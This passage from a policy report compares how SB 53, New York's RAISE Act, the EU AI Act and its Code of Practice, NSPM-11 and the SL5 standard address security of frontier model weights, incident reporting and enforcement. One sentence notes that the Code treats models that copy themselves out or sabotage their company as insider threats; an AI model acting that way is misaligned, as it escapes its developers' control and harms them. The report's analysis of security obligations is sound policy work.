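So it matters which document contains a promise. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with the act. That plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers the protection of weights and is the one California can enforce, whereas Anthropic describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

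California's law gives regulators limited evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the bill, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. An engineer could therefore sell a checkpoint to a foreign buyer without triggering a report, at least until someone was hurt. The state has no routine right under the act to inspect access logs, though the attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half a percent of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra.

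New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's approach, requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer has noticed the incident. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

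### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice explains how developers can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must meet the act's requirements in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties described here, and Meta refused to sign.

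Under the Code, signatories must define a security goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The Code lists measures against insiders, including background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and checks for tampering in training data. It also counts models that copy themselves out or sabotage the company as insider threats. A company may use other measures that achieve the same objective.

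The Code is therefore much more specific than SB 53. A signatory would find it hard to exclude everyone with access to weight systems from its security goal, since the background checks are for them. It could still argue that its current models do not justify protection against the most determined of these people.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its power to request information probably covers access logs. Under the Code, signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one is injured.

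### Federal contracts and the SL5 standard

Government memoranda and technical standards can influence a lab without binding it directly. NSPM-11, a US national security presidential memorandum of June 2026, instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself oblige a private company to restrict its engineers' access. But agencies can write security conditions into their contracts, and a company that wants the work must accept them.

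The SL5 standard, meant to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements a lab could build to, is voluntary. It could gain some indirect legal force in California, where a developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. But a company could comply by explaining why it had not adopted the standard.

| Instrument | Whom it binds in December 2026 | Evidence an authority can obtain |
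|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, incident reports, risk summaries; other records through a lawsuit |
| RAISE Act | Nobody until January 2027 | Published framework and incident reports, once in force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Documents, further information, access to the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories use it to show compliance with the act | Security goal, model reports, breach reports |
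| NSPM-11 | Federal agencies | Whatever a contract allows |
| SL5 standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | None on its own authority |
| Companies' voluntary policies | Nobody, unless another law or contract applies | Whatever the company publishes |
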